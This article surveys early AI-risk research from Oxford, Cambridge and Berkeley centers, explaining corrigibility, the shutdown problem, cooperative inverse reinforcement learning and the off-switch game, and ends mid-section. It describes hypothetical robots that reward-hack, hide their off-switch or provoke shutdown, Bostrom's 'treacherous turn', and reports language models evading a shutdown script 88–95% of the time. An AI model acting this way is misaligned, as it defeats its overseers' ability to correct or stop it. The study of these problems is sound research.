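# Early research from the academic AI-risk centers of 2015–2017 and its later influence

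## The research centers, their early papers and what counts as influence

Between 2015 and 2019, researchers at four university centers (one at Berkeley, one at Oxford, two at Cambridge) published the first sizeable body of academic work on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. Some of it presented mathematical models of a machine that works out what a person wants, or one that a person can reliably switch off. The rest dealt with policy, deliberate misuse and the stories people tell about intelligent machines. Much in later research and regulation resembles these early ideas, in some cases by coincidence.

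### The four centers

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in 2005, and it closed on 16 April 2024. In its early years it worked largely on the ethics of human enhancement, according to *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024). FHI turned to AI around 2011, after the AI chapter of Bostrom's planned book on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects) grew too long for the book. It then hired two technical safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, and in 2017 it added an AI governance program, known as GovAI.

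The astronomer Martin Rees, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and the philosopher Huw Price set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge in 2012. Its first postdoctoral researchers didn't arrive until September 2015, according to its *About us* page. CSER covers biological and environmental risks as well as AI.

The second Cambridge body, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), grew out of the first. CSER announced the centre in December 2015, with a £10 million grant from the Leverhulme Trust (*Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, 2015). CFI launched in 2016 (CFI, *About the project*), in October according to Price's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*. Its staff include historians and literary scholars as well as computer scientists.

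Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) is the most technical of the four. CHAI's notice *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI* (29 August 2016) records a five-year grant of $5,555,550 from the Open Philanthropy Project to launch the center under the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Russell's *CHAI Progress Report* (2022) gives the center's aim as reorienting AI research toward systems that are provably beneficial and stay under human control.

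### Whose work it was

Assigning each work to one center is partly a judgment call. The Berkeley group's first paper on the subject, *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), appeared while CHAI was still being set up, and its four authors listed only Berkeley's department of electrical engineering and computer science as their affiliation. The paper can still be linked to CHAI through its authors, three of whom took leading roles in the center. Russell headed it, and TerraSwarm's *PI Pieter Abeel Co-Principal Investigator for New Center for Human-Compatible Aritificial Intelligence* (2016), a notice from a program that funded other work of Abbeel's, lists Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan among the co-principal investigators. *The Off-Switch Game*, by the same four, is easier to place because Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible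 AI* dates its first posting to 24 November 2016. A 2017 paper on inverse reward design and Russell's book *Human Compatible* came later.

Armstrong, at Oxford, wrote *Safely interruptible agents* (2016) with Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind, so a company laboratory shares the credit. FHI's list of key papers includes that paper and Bostrom's 2017 paper on openness, but omits Armstrong's 2017 papers on low-impact AI and on oracles (systems that only answer questions). The 2018 report on malicious uses of AI had authors from many institutions, including CSER. Dafoe (2018), in *GovAI Annual Report 2018*, calls the malicious-use report "incubated and largely prepared by GovAI/FHI" and lists it alongside a paper on policy for superintelligent AI. CFI ran its AI Narratives project, on public stories about AI, jointly with the Royal Society.

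| Work | Authors | Center | Year | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning | Hadfield-Menell and colleagues | CHAI, then forming | 2016 | How can a robot serve a goal that only the human knows? |
| *Safely interruptible agents* | Orseau and Armstrong | FHI, with Google DeepMind | 2016 | Can a learning agent avoid learning to resist interruption? |
| The off-switch game | Hadfield-Menell and colleagues | CHAI | 2016 | When does a robot gain by letting a person switch it off? |
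| Inverse reward design | Hadfield-Menell and colleagues | CHAI | 2017 | What does a badly written goal reveal about the intended one? |
| Low-impact AI | Armstrong and Levinstein | FHI | 2017 | How can a designer penalize side effects nobody listed? |
| Counterfactual oracles | Armstrong and O'Rorke | FHI | 2017 | Can a system answer questions without steering events? |
| Openness in AI development | Bostrom | FHI | 2017 | Who gains and who loses if laboratories publish everything? |
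| Policy for superintelligent AI | Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn | FHI | 2018 | What should policy aim at if machines surpass people? |
| Malicious uses of AI | Brundage, Avin and colleagues | FHI, CSER and others | 2018 | How might people misuse AI, and what would limit the harm? |
| AI Narratives | Cave and colleagues | CFI, with the Royal Society | 2018 | How do stories about AI affect research and regulation? |
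| *Human Compatible* | Russell | CHAI | 2019 | On what principles should AI as a whole rest? |

### The basic concepts, through one robot

A household vacuum robot can illustrate most of the vocabulary in the technical papers. Its *reward function* is a rule that assigns a number to each outcome or action, and its designers build the robot to make the total as large as possible over time. Its *policy* is a rule that determines what it does in each situation, such as going to the living room when it is in the hall with an empty bin, or sucking up dirt when it is on top of some.

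A *Markov decision process* (MDP) combines a set of states (where the robot is, where the dirt lies, how full the bin is), a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a reward function. Given the present state, earlier history doesn't affect what happens next. The goal is to maximize the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where the discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

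Hadfield-Menell and colleagues borrow a textbook example of how this goes wrong. If the designer rewards the act of cleaning up dirt, the best policy is to repeatedly dump the dirt and clean it up again. Suppose a room has three piles of dirt, each pile sucked up earns one point, and γ is 0.9. Cleaning the room and stopping earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. Cleaning the room and then forever tipping one pile out and sucking it back up earns about 6.16. The points are a *proxy reward*, which is the reward the designer wrote down and may differ from what the designer wants. Scoring well on the proxy in a way that defeats its purpose is called *reward hacking*.

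Real robots see only part of the world. In a *partially observable MDP* (POMDP), the robot acts on a belief, a probability for each state it might be in, and updates it with every observation. The hidden part could be dirt under the sofa or what the owner wants. Suppose a kitchen robot starts with even odds on whether its owner wants coffee or tea. It sees the owner reach for the coffee tin, which an owner who wants coffee does nine times in ten and one who wants tea does one time in ten. Bayes' rule raises the probability of coffee from 0.5 to 0.9.

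Inferring the reward function behind behavior in this way is called *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL). The inference is ambiguous because many reward functions usually fit the same behavior. For example, someone who walks to the kitchen at seven might want coffee or might want to feed the cat. Another problem is that a robot that simply copied the owner's reward function would try to get coffee for itself instead of fetching it for her.

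The last term, *corrigibility*, is a system's disposition to let people correct it, change it or switch it off. The dirt-dumping robot shows why nobody can take this for granted. It scores 2.71 points if its owner switches it off after the third pile and 6.16 if it keeps running. Because staying on gains it 3.45 points, it would still score higher after a modest effort to keep the owner away from the switch.

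### The shutdown problem in 2014 and 2015

Researchers had noticed this incentive well before the Berkeley center existed. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined a person in a room with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. He noted that this arrangement fails because the AI can take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. He proposed making the AI indifferent to whether the explosives go off.

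Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought concern about AI risk to a wide audience. Much of its argument rests on two claims that Bostrom had already made in a 2012 paper. The first is that high intelligence does not guarantee good goals. The second, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that certain intermediate aims, such as staying in operation, help with almost any goal. The book also introduced the term "treacherous turn" for what happens when a system behaves as its makers wish only until it is strong enough to escape correction.

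*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) presented the technical statement of the problem at a workshop in January 2015. Three researchers from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit outside the universities, wrote it with Armstrong from FHI. The paper calls a system corrigible if it meets at least four conditions. It tolerates, and preferably assists, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least reports the damage. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it even as it builds new subsystems or changes itself.

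To get a grip on this they studied a small case, an agent with a shutdown button. The agent takes one action, the programmers press the button or don't, and the agent takes a second action. The programmers have a first attempt at stating their goals, a utility function U_N, which may contain mistakes, and a second function U_S that rewards shutting down. (A utility function plays the part of a reward function here, scoring the whole course of events at once.) The task is to combine the two into one function U that meets five requirements:

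1. U rewards shutting down when someone presses the button.
2. U gives no incentive to prevent the press.
3. U gives no incentive to cause the press.
4. U gives an incentive to build other agents only insofar as they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise the agent maximizes U_N.

The obvious combination uses U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does, with a payment c for shutting down on command. Soares and colleagues proved that this goes wrong in two directions. If c is too low, some costly action that makes a press less likely beats honest work; if c is too high, some costly action that makes a press more likely does. The vacuum robot again, with invented numbers:

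| First action | Chance of a press | Value if no press | Expected total, c = 5 | c = 10 | c = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean normally | 0.5 | 10 | 7.5 | **10** | 12.5 |
| Hide the button | 0.1 | 9 | **8.6** | 9.1 | 9.6 |
| Ruin the carpet so that the owner presses | 0.9 | 9 | 5.4 | 9.9 | **14.4** |

The robot does best by cleaning normally when c is between 7.75 and 10.25, but only because each trick loses it a point. Without that penalty, it would do better to hide the button whenever c was below 10 and to ruin the carpet whenever c was above 10. At exactly 10, being shut down is worth as much to the robot as carrying on, so it has no reason to do either. Soares and colleagues therefore set c equal to the most utility available when nobody presses the button, and suggested that an agent of this kind "may need to be indifferent" to the press. The finding that designers can at best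 make an agent indifferent to shutdown thus applies only to expected-utility maximizers built by joining two functions.

Indifference is also fragile. An indifferent robot has no reason to repair a broken button, and *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) adds that the robot would prefer to dismantle the button if its parts were even slightly useful for something else. According to *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), the 2015 paper itself proved that the designs it considered fail the fourth requirement, on building other agents. The 2015 paper called the problem "wide-open".

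"Corrigibility" also considers and rejects two remedies that sound easier. It argues that penalizing deception only leads the agent to search for ways of influencing people that fall outside the definition of deception. The second remedy is to leave the agent uncertain about its own utility function. The paper's counterexample is an agent told to maximize people's inner satisfaction but unsure what that requires. The agent would be keen to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, yet would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. A year later the Berkeley group built its whole program on this sort of uncertainty, so the two camps disagreed on substance.

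Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, raises a more basic objection to the premise that agents will resist shutdown at all. An agent may have many goals, some of which, such as respect for human preferences, conflict with self-preservation. Even if staying on serves one goal, it may not serve the agent's goals as a whole. This objection does not affect the 2015 theorems, which take the payoffs as given, but it does apply to the argument that real systems will have such payoffs.

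### Four tests of influence

The most demanding test is adoption, which means that a company uses the method in a deployed system, or a law or standard contains the rule. A matching feature is not enough without a design document, a drafting record or a statement by the people responsible that traces it back to the early work.

Descent in research is easier to check, because scholars cite the work they use. Later work descends from an idea if it demonstrably takes over a definition, theorem or algorithm and builds on it. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* qualifies because it starts from the five requirements of 2015.

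An idea can also last as vocabulary or as a problem statement after researchers have dropped the original method. Thorstad's 2026 paper starts from the four conditions of 2015 and identifies two literatures on the shutdown problem, one that uses it to argue that AI threatens human survival and one that looks for technical solutions. He discusses an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a list of math problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, got around the script between 88% and 95% of the time. Thorstad is unimpressed, partly because researchers at DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply. The experiment addresses the same question as the 2015 paper but does not use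 U_N and U_S.

Similarity between earlier and later work does not count as influence without a traceable link, though the two are easy to confuse. Russell reports a formal result that many settings studied by other safety groups fit within the framework of *assistance games*, the later and broader name for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. That result would hold even if none of those groups had read a Berkeley paper, so it does not by itself show influence. The distinction matters most for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training method behind chat assistants.

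Citation counts are weak evidence of influence, because a passing mention in a literature review, a refutation and a direct use each add one to the total. Press coverage and online attention are even weaker evidence, because they don't show whether anyone acted differently. Dafoe reports that over 50 outlets covered the malicious-use report, and that a survey of AI experts by his group and others was the 16th most discussed article of 2017 on Altmetric, a service that tracks online attention.

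Shared staff is also weak evidence of influence. Russell records that two of CHAI's doctoral graduates, Rohin Shah and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, went to DeepMind and MIT respectively. People who move like this could carry ideas with them, but they also change their minds and take up their new employer's projects. The field is also so small that almost everyone is connected, so finding a person in common between two groups proves little. Bostrom and CSER's Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh led a joint Oxford-Cambridge center on AI strategy, Russell collaborated on the founding of CFI, and CFI had a branch at Berkeley.

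Better evidence would be a dated chain of work, with each step citing the one before, that results in a change to something specific, such as an algorithm, a clause in a rule or a decision about what to release. It should also show whether other groups reached the same idea independently, because if they did, the idea would probably have arrived anyway. Sandberg, who spent years at FHI, acknowledges in his history of the institute that FHI was not the only early actor on many of its topics, and that many of its outside associates did "the lion's share of field building".

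## Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a game in which a human and a robot share a reward function that only the human knows. The robot has to infer what she wants from her actions while helping her get it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed the game as a formal definition of value alignment, the problem of getting a machine to pursue what people want.

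### The parts of the game

A CIRL game consists of:

- a set of world states S, which both players can see;
- a set of actions for the human, Aᴴ, and another for the robot, Aᴿ;
- a transition rule T, which gives the probability of each next state from the present state and both players' actions;
- a set Θ of possible reward parameters, one of which, θ, describes what this particular human wants;
- a reward function R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), whose value both players receive;
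- a starting distribution P₀ over states and values of θ, which both players know;
- a discount factor γ.

At the start, a state and a value of θ are drawn from P₀. Only the human sees θ, which stays fixed for the rest of the game. At every step, the players observe the state, choose their actions, receive the same reward and see each other's action. A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, and the optimal pair has the highest expected sum of discounted rewards. In the kitchen example, θ is either coffee or tea, each equally likely under P₀, and reaching for the coffee tin is one of the actions in Aᴴ.

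One problem with ordinary IRL is that a robot learning from a human who wants coffee can end up wanting coffee for itself. CIRL avoids this by defining the reward as the human's. The robot's objective stays fixed while it updates its estimate of θ, the parameters of the human's reward function.

IRL's other problem is that it assumes the human is an expert who does the task efficiently and ignores the robot watching her. Someone who quickly makes one cup of coffee teaches the robot very little, because she doesn't show it where the spare coffee is or what to do if the pot has stood on the hot plate too long. In a CIRL game she has a reason to show these things, since a better-informed robot gets more reward for both of them. For the same reason, the robot benefits from asking what the button with the steam symbol does, so neither teaching nor asking has to be written into either player's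 goals.

In 2014, Alan Fern and colleagues had already published a similar model of helping someone whose goal is hidden, called the hidden-goal MDP, but they treated the person as part of the environment. The Berkeley group modeled the person as a player who can take the robot's beliefs into account when planning, and their results on teaching depend on that change.

CIRL also makes a large assumption, that engineers have already built a robot that pursues θ, whatever θ turns out to be. It describes how such a robot should behave but leaves open how to build one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the robot to an employee whose employer has to set the right incentives. They note that an employee has their own desires, whereas a robot's misalignment comes entirely from not knowing the reward function. This claim about the robot holds if it has already been built to pursue θ.

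### Why the robot only needs its belief

Cooperation between two players who have seen different things is usually very hard to plan, because each has to reason about what the other has observed, what the other thinks it has observed, and so on. Computer scientists call this kind of problem a decentralized POMDP, and general methods for solving one take time that grows doubly exponentially with the size of the problem.

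CIRL is easier because the only private information is θ, which only the human knows. Both players see every state and action, so the human can work out what the robot believes at any moment.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to turn the two-player game into a problem for a single decision-maker, a coordinator who sees everything except θ. At each step the coordinator tells the robot what to do and gives the human one instruction for every possible θ, such as "if you want coffee, reach for the tin; if you want tea, fill the kettle". The human follows the instruction that applies to her. The coordinator faces an ordinary POMDP whose state combines the world state with the hidden θ, so the number of states is the number of world states times the number of possible θ. The paper's first theorem is that for any pair of policies in the game, the coordinator has a policy that earns the same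 total reward.

A decision-maker in a POMDP can act optimally using only its current belief, without keeping the history. Some optimal pair of policies therefore depends on the past only through the current state and the robot's belief about θ. A robot that puts the chance of coffee at 0.9 can act on that number whether it came from one clear hint or several vague ones.

The remaining problem is still hard, as the authors acknowledged. At each step, the coordinator has to choose among all possible instruction sheets, and their number is the number of human actions raised to the power of the number of possible values of θ. With four actions and ten possible goals, there are 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, sheets, and the coordinator must consider each one in combination with every action the robot could take. An eleventh goal would multiply the number of sheets by four.

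Another objection is that no coordinator exists. The optimal policy pair is the best the two could do if they agreed on everything before the human learned θ, but nobody can program the human to keep her side of the agreement. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this "clearly infeasible in reality" and leave the problem to future work. Coordination is even harder when several pairs are equally good. For example, the human might tap the left side of the counter for coffee and the right side for tea in one optimal pair, and do the reverse in another. If the robot follows one convention and the human follows the other, the robot will bring the wrong drink every time.

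Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games*, removed the need for prior agreement by fixing who moves first. The robot commits to a policy, the human sees it, and she responds, perhaps imperfectly. In their example, the human walks through a maze toward a target the robot doesn't know, and the robot decides which doors to unlock. Her route through each layout reveals something different about her target, so the robot can choose informative layouts. This replaces the strong assumption of prior agreement with a milder one, that the human understands the robot's policy. That assumption is reasonable for a maze with visible doors but would be harder to defend for a robot with a complicated policy.

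### Paperclips and staples

A small example about office supplies shows most clearly that a human should teach. The human moves first and can make two staples, two paperclips, or one of each. The robot watches, then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips, or 50 of each, and the game ends. The human values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ, where every θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely beforehand.

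Suppose first that the robot expects an "expert", a human who makes whatever is worth most to her on her own turn. She makes two staples if θ is below 0.5, two paperclips if it is above 0.5, and one of each only if it is exactly 0.5. When the robot sees two staples, it concludes that θ lies between 0 and 0.5, with a mean of 0.25. It will learn nothing more, so by the paper's second theorem its best choice is to act as if θ were equal to that mean. At 0.25, making 90 staples is worth 67.5 and making 50 of each is worth 50, so it makes the staples.

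| Human makes | Robot's estimate of θ | Robot makes | Total for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 0.25 | 90 staples | 92(1 − θ) |
| 1 of each | 0.5 | 50 of each | 51 |
| 2 paperclips | 0.75 | 90 paperclips | 92θ |

A human whose θ is 0.49 very slightly prefers staples. If she acts as an expert, her two staples are worth 1.02 and the robot's 90 are worth 45.9, for a total of 46.92. If she makes one of each instead, her own work is worth 0.02 less, but the robot makes 50 of each, which is worth 4.1 more, and the total rises to 51.

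By the same comparison, she should make one of each when θ is between 41/92 (about 0.446) and 51/92 (about 0.554). One of each is at least as good as two staples when 51 ≥ 92(1 − θ), which gives the lower bound, and at least as good as two paperclips when 51 ≥ 92θ, which gives the upper bound. A pure expert would make one of each only when θ is 0.5.

Knowing that she plays this way gives the robot no reason to change its responses. When it sees one of each, it can now infer that θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92. The mean is still 0.5, so 50 of each is still its best reply. The two policies are therefore best responses to each other, but the expert policy is not a best response to the robot that expects it. The paper's third theorem is that in some games, a human does better by not giving an expert demonstration to a robot that assumes one.

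The size of the improvement depends on the game. In this one, only about 11% of the possible values of θ fall inside the interval, and the pair's total, averaged over all possible values, rises from 69 to about 69.3. The example proves that teaching can raise the pair's total, but a larger test was needed to see whether it can do so by much.

### The grid experiment

For that test, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a robot on a grid whose squares carry different rewards. During the first half of the game, the human steers the robot while it observes. The robot then starts from a random square and acts alone. A square's reward depends on how close it is to landmarks, called "features", and θ gives each landmark's weight. Both players know where the landmarks are, but only the human knows the weights.

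The simulated human gave either an expert demonstration, which collects as much reward as possible, or an instructive one. To produce the instructive kind, the researchers chose the path τ that maximizes

φ(τ)ᵀθ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

where φ(τ) measures how much of each feature the path takes in and φ_θ is the amount the robot would expect on average from someone with weights θ. The first term is the reward along the path. The second is a penalty for giving the robot a misleading picture, and η sets the balance between the two. In the case the authors illustrate, the expert goes straight to the best area and stays there, so the robot learns where that area is and little else. The instructive path visits both good areas.

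The researchers drew 500 random settings of the weights and tested both kinds of demonstration on each, once with 3 features and once with 10. They measured the robot's regret, which is the reward it loses by acting on inferred weights instead of the true ones, and the errors in its inferred rewards and predicted paths. Instructive demonstrations did better on every measure with either number of features. Their advantage was larger with 3 features on two of the three measures, which suggests that a reward function with fewer features is easier to teach.

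A program generated the demonstrations, and no people took part. The program used the true weights and information about how the robot would interpret each path. The result therefore shows what a well-informed teacher could achieve, but provides little evidence about whether an ordinary person would teach this well.

A follow-up test found that, even with an ideal human teacher, the robot's regret depended on how closely it expected her to follow the best path. Regret was lowest when it expected her to be fairly good but not perfect. A robot that expects random behavior learns nothing from what it sees, and one that expects perfection can't tell apart the many reward functions that share the same best path.

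### A faster method, and humans who don't teach

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) addressed the amount of computation required and part of the problem of human error. Three of the four original authors contributed to it. A Bellman update is the basic step in planning backward from the end of a game. It computes the value of acting now from the values already computed for later steps.

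Their improvement relies on the human having full information. Given a plan for the robot, including how it would respond to each thing she could do, someone who knows θ can work out the value of each of her actions and pick the best. The planner can do the same calculation for each θ, so it only has to search over the robot's actions and not the instruction sheets. Malik and colleagues proved that the resulting policy is still optimal and that the computation needed for each planning step falls by a factor equal to the number of sheets.

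The researchers tested the new method on a cooking game. The human wants one of several recipes, but the robot doesn't know which. On each turn, the human and the robot can each add one ingredient or wait. With two ingredients and three possible recipes, the standard method took about 395 seconds and the new one took 0.11 seconds. With four recipes, the standard method ran out of memory, while the new one handled six recipes in about 0.3 seconds.

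The same change relaxed the assumption that the human is perfectly rational. The planner only needs a rule that links the value of her actions to the probability that she takes them. A common rule makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the action's value to her and β sets how reliably she picks good actions.

In a slightly richer game, the human wants either a sandwich (two bread, one meat) or tomato soup (one bread, one meat, two tomatoes), and her actions teach the robot which one. The robot starts by preparing the meat. If she wants soup, she adds tomatoes, which the sandwich doesn't need. If she wants a sandwich, she waits instead of adding bread, because bread fits both recipes. A robot that expects to be taught can infer from her waiting that she doesn't want soup, since she would otherwise have added tomatoes. A pair following the optimal solution made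 the right dish every time, while a pair following ordinary IRL failed in up to half of the games.

This can go wrong, since a cook may also wait because she has paused to answer the phone. In simulations by Malik and colleagues, averaged over robots trained with different assumptions, the human and robot made the right dish more than 90% of the time if the human taught as CIRL predicts, even if she made random errors. If she ignored the robot's need to learn, success fell to about 70%, and to about 40% if she also made errors. The benefit therefore depends heavily on whether real people teach. The researchers found some encouraging signs that they do in a pilot study, which they described as very preliminary.

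Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, argue that a robot should expect teaching anyway. Fernández Fisac was a co-author of the 2018 paper. In their example, a human and a robot build one of two shapes from blocks. At one point, the shape the human wants requires a block at the side, while the other could take its next block either at the side or on top. An ordinary IRL robot assumes that an efficient person would always place the block at the side if she wanted the first shape, and would do so half the time if she wanted the second. When she places it there, the odds in favor of the first shape only double. If the robot began with a probability of 1/4 for the shape she wants, it ends with 0.4 and builds the wrong one. Putting the block on top would only make it more certain of the wrong shape. Whenever the starting probability is below 1/3, neither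 move can stop the robot from building the wrong shape.

Their robot gets past this by simulating a short chain of reasoning. It models a human who ignores it, then a naive robot that learns from that human, and then a human who chooses her moves to inform the naive robot. It interprets the real person's actions as those of this teaching human. Both players can work through the same steps separately and arrive at the same code, which also addresses the coordination problem. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that for a certain class of games this gives an optimal solution after one round, and that the robot can identify the goal from a single human action.

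The class is narrow because each goal must have its own distinguishing action, and they note that assistance games in general remain intractable. They also argue that reading actions as signals makes the robot more responsive to the human, whether or not she intends to teach. The argument is fair for the block example, where the ordinary robot leaves her powerless, but the robot could still confidently misread her, and the 2018 figures for humans who don't teach suggest that this risk is considerable.

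### AssistanceZero

Until recently, researchers could solve only small games with about ten possible goals. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, including Russell and Dragan, worked on a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. They use the newer name "assistance games" for both CIRL and Fern's hidden-goal MDP.

Their game takes place in a version of Minecraft, a computer game in which players build things from blocks. Only the human sees the plan of the house. The human and the assistant work in a space of 11 by 10 by 10 positions with ten types of block (counting air). Every correct placement or removal earns the pair one point, and every wrong one loses them a point. The assistant can help with some tasks, such as digging out a foundation, while knowing little about the plan, but it needs to know a lot to add decorations.

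Laidlaw and colleagues first tried proximal policy optimization (PPO), a popular algorithm that improves a policy by trial and error. They trained and tested the assistants with a simulated human that imitated recordings of real players.

| Assistant | House completed | Human's building actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO with memory (recurrent) | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
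| Best PPO version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The recurrent PPO assistant gave no help. Most blocks it places early in training are wrong, so it learns to stop placing blocks. The researchers think the deeper problem is that PPO has to learn to guess the plan while also learning to act on its guess, from a reward that also varies with the human's actions. They got slightly better results by rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks and encouraging it to place correct ones. However, they point out that an assistant with that reward is no longer playing an assistance game and could earn more reward by keeping the human from building so that it can place the blocks itself.

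AssistanceZero separates predicting the human's goal from choosing actions. It extends AlphaZero, which learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level by searching ahead through possible moves. This search requires knowing the reward for each move and what the other player will do next, and in an assistance game both depend on the hidden goal. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to predict the block at each position of the finished house and the human's next action, along with the usual estimates of which moves are good. The search uses these predictions to compare moves. Once trained, the assistant did just as well without the search, so its advantage over PPO comes from how it learned, not from extra computation during play.

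The method depends on the model of the human, and the researchers compared eight such models. Those that assumed people play to maximize reward built houses much faster than real players and predicted the players' actions badly. Models that only imitated recordings predicted well but built too slowly. The best compromise combined imitation with planning, and assistants trained with this type of model generally also worked best when paired with the other human models.

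The 2016 theory solves for an optimal pair of human and assistant, whereas Laidlaw and colleagues fix the model of the human in advance and look for the best assistant to go with it. Their formal model of the human does not take the assistant's beliefs into account, so it includes teaching only to the extent that the recorded players happened to teach. Fixing the human model makes the calculation possible and avoids assuming perfect coordination, but it also brings the problem closer to Fern's version than to the original CIRL game.

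Sixteen people then built houses alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate an expert, and with an expert human, in random order. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at an average of 3.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed that AssistanceZero would remove the rest of a mistake after they broke one or two wrong blocks.

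These are the best results so far for an assistance game with real people, but they do not show whether assistance games produce better assistants than reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Laidlaw and colleagues present assistance games as an alternative to RLHF, but they tested against an assistant that had gone through only the imitation stage that normally precedes it. They explain that RLHF requires people to compare single responses, and that it is hard to judge whether a step to the left was more helpful than a step up.

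### Language models

A chat assistant faces the problem that CIRL describes, since its user knows what she wants and the assistant has to find out. Laidlaw and colleagues sketch a game for training such an assistant but leave it to future work. Messages would be the actions, and a written description of a task would be the hidden θ. One language model would play the user, and another would judge from the description whether the assistant had completed the task.

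The original definition doesn't fit conversation very well. In *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, co-written by Hadfield-Menell, Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025) point out that CIRL assumes a goal that never changes and comes from a list known in advance. Someone shopping for a cake may begin by asking for ingredients, then decide on a vanilla cake for twelve, and later add that it can't contain dairy. Ma, Qu and colleagues replace θ with a set of goals, written in plain language, that can grow and shrink during the conversation. A language model proposes goals, discards unlikely ones and ranks the rest. In tests on shopping, household tasks and coding, mostly with simulated users, their method matched users' wishes better than methods that didn't explicitly track goals. It is an approximation, and they don't claim that it is optimal or that its estimates will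 settle on the right answer.

In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) use an assistance game to decide when a language model should ask a question. None of them worked on the 2016 paper, but they explicitly take their framework from it. Their method, REVOIR, compares the expected reward of acting now with that of acting after an answer, minus a penalty for the question and reply, and chooses the better option.

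The kitchen robot illustrates the rule. Suppose the right drink is worth 1, the wrong one is worth 0, and asking a question subtracts 0.1. If coffee and tea are equally likely to be the right drink, acting at once is worth 0.5 and asking is worth 0.9, so the robot should ask. If it is 95% sure of coffee, acting is worth 0.95, so it should pour. If the owner can send back a wrong drink and get the right one with a total loss of only 0.05, acting at even odds is worth 0.975, so the robot should pour and let her correct it.

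On a set of simulated cooking tasks with hidden preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of the preferences when it had examples of other users. A model specially trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also found that giving ordinary reasoning models more time to think generally made them ask fewer questions, even when asking would have helped. But REVOIR looks only one question ahead, and its performance with real people is unknown because language models played the users.

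Other work has a similar structure but was not clearly influenced by cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes training an assistant by reinforcement learning on conversations with a simulated user whose goal the assistant can't see. This setup resembles an assistance game, but anyone who trains a chatbot on simulated conversations could arrive at it independently.

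None of these papers reports that an AI developer uses assistance games to train or run a product. CIRL's influence on research is well documented. Later researchers adopted its definition and improved its algorithms, though members of the original group wrote much of that work.

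## The off-switch game

The off-switch game models a single decision by a robot that could stop a person from turning it off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues used it in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) to argue that a robot has a reason to leave its switch alone if it is trying to serve someone and isn't sure what she wants. In 2015, Soares and colleagues had dismissed uncertainty as a remedy. The Berkeley group answered that such a robot should treat a person's hand on the switch as evidence that it is about to do something she doesn't want.

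The robot is considering an action whose value to the human is U. She knows U, while the robot only has a probability for each value U might take. The robot moves first and has three options:

- It can act at once without consulting her, for example by disabling the switch first. Both players then receive U.
- It can tell her what it proposes and wait. If she lets it proceed, both receive U, and if she switches it off, both receive 0.
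- It can switch itself off, which gives both of them 0.

Let π(U) be the probability that she lets the action proceed. The robot's incentive to wait is

Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0)

The first term is the payoff the robot expects from waiting, and the second is the best payoff it can expect without the human. If Δ is positive, the robot does better by leaving her in control of the switch.

Suppose a household robot proposes to throw out a pile of papers. Throwing them out is worth +10 if they are rubbish and −10 if the owner needs them, and the robot puts the probability of rubbish, q, at 0.6. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the owner always judges correctly, waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because she approves when the papers are rubbish and stops the robot when they aren't. Δ is therefore 6 − 2 = 4.

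### Why waiting never loses

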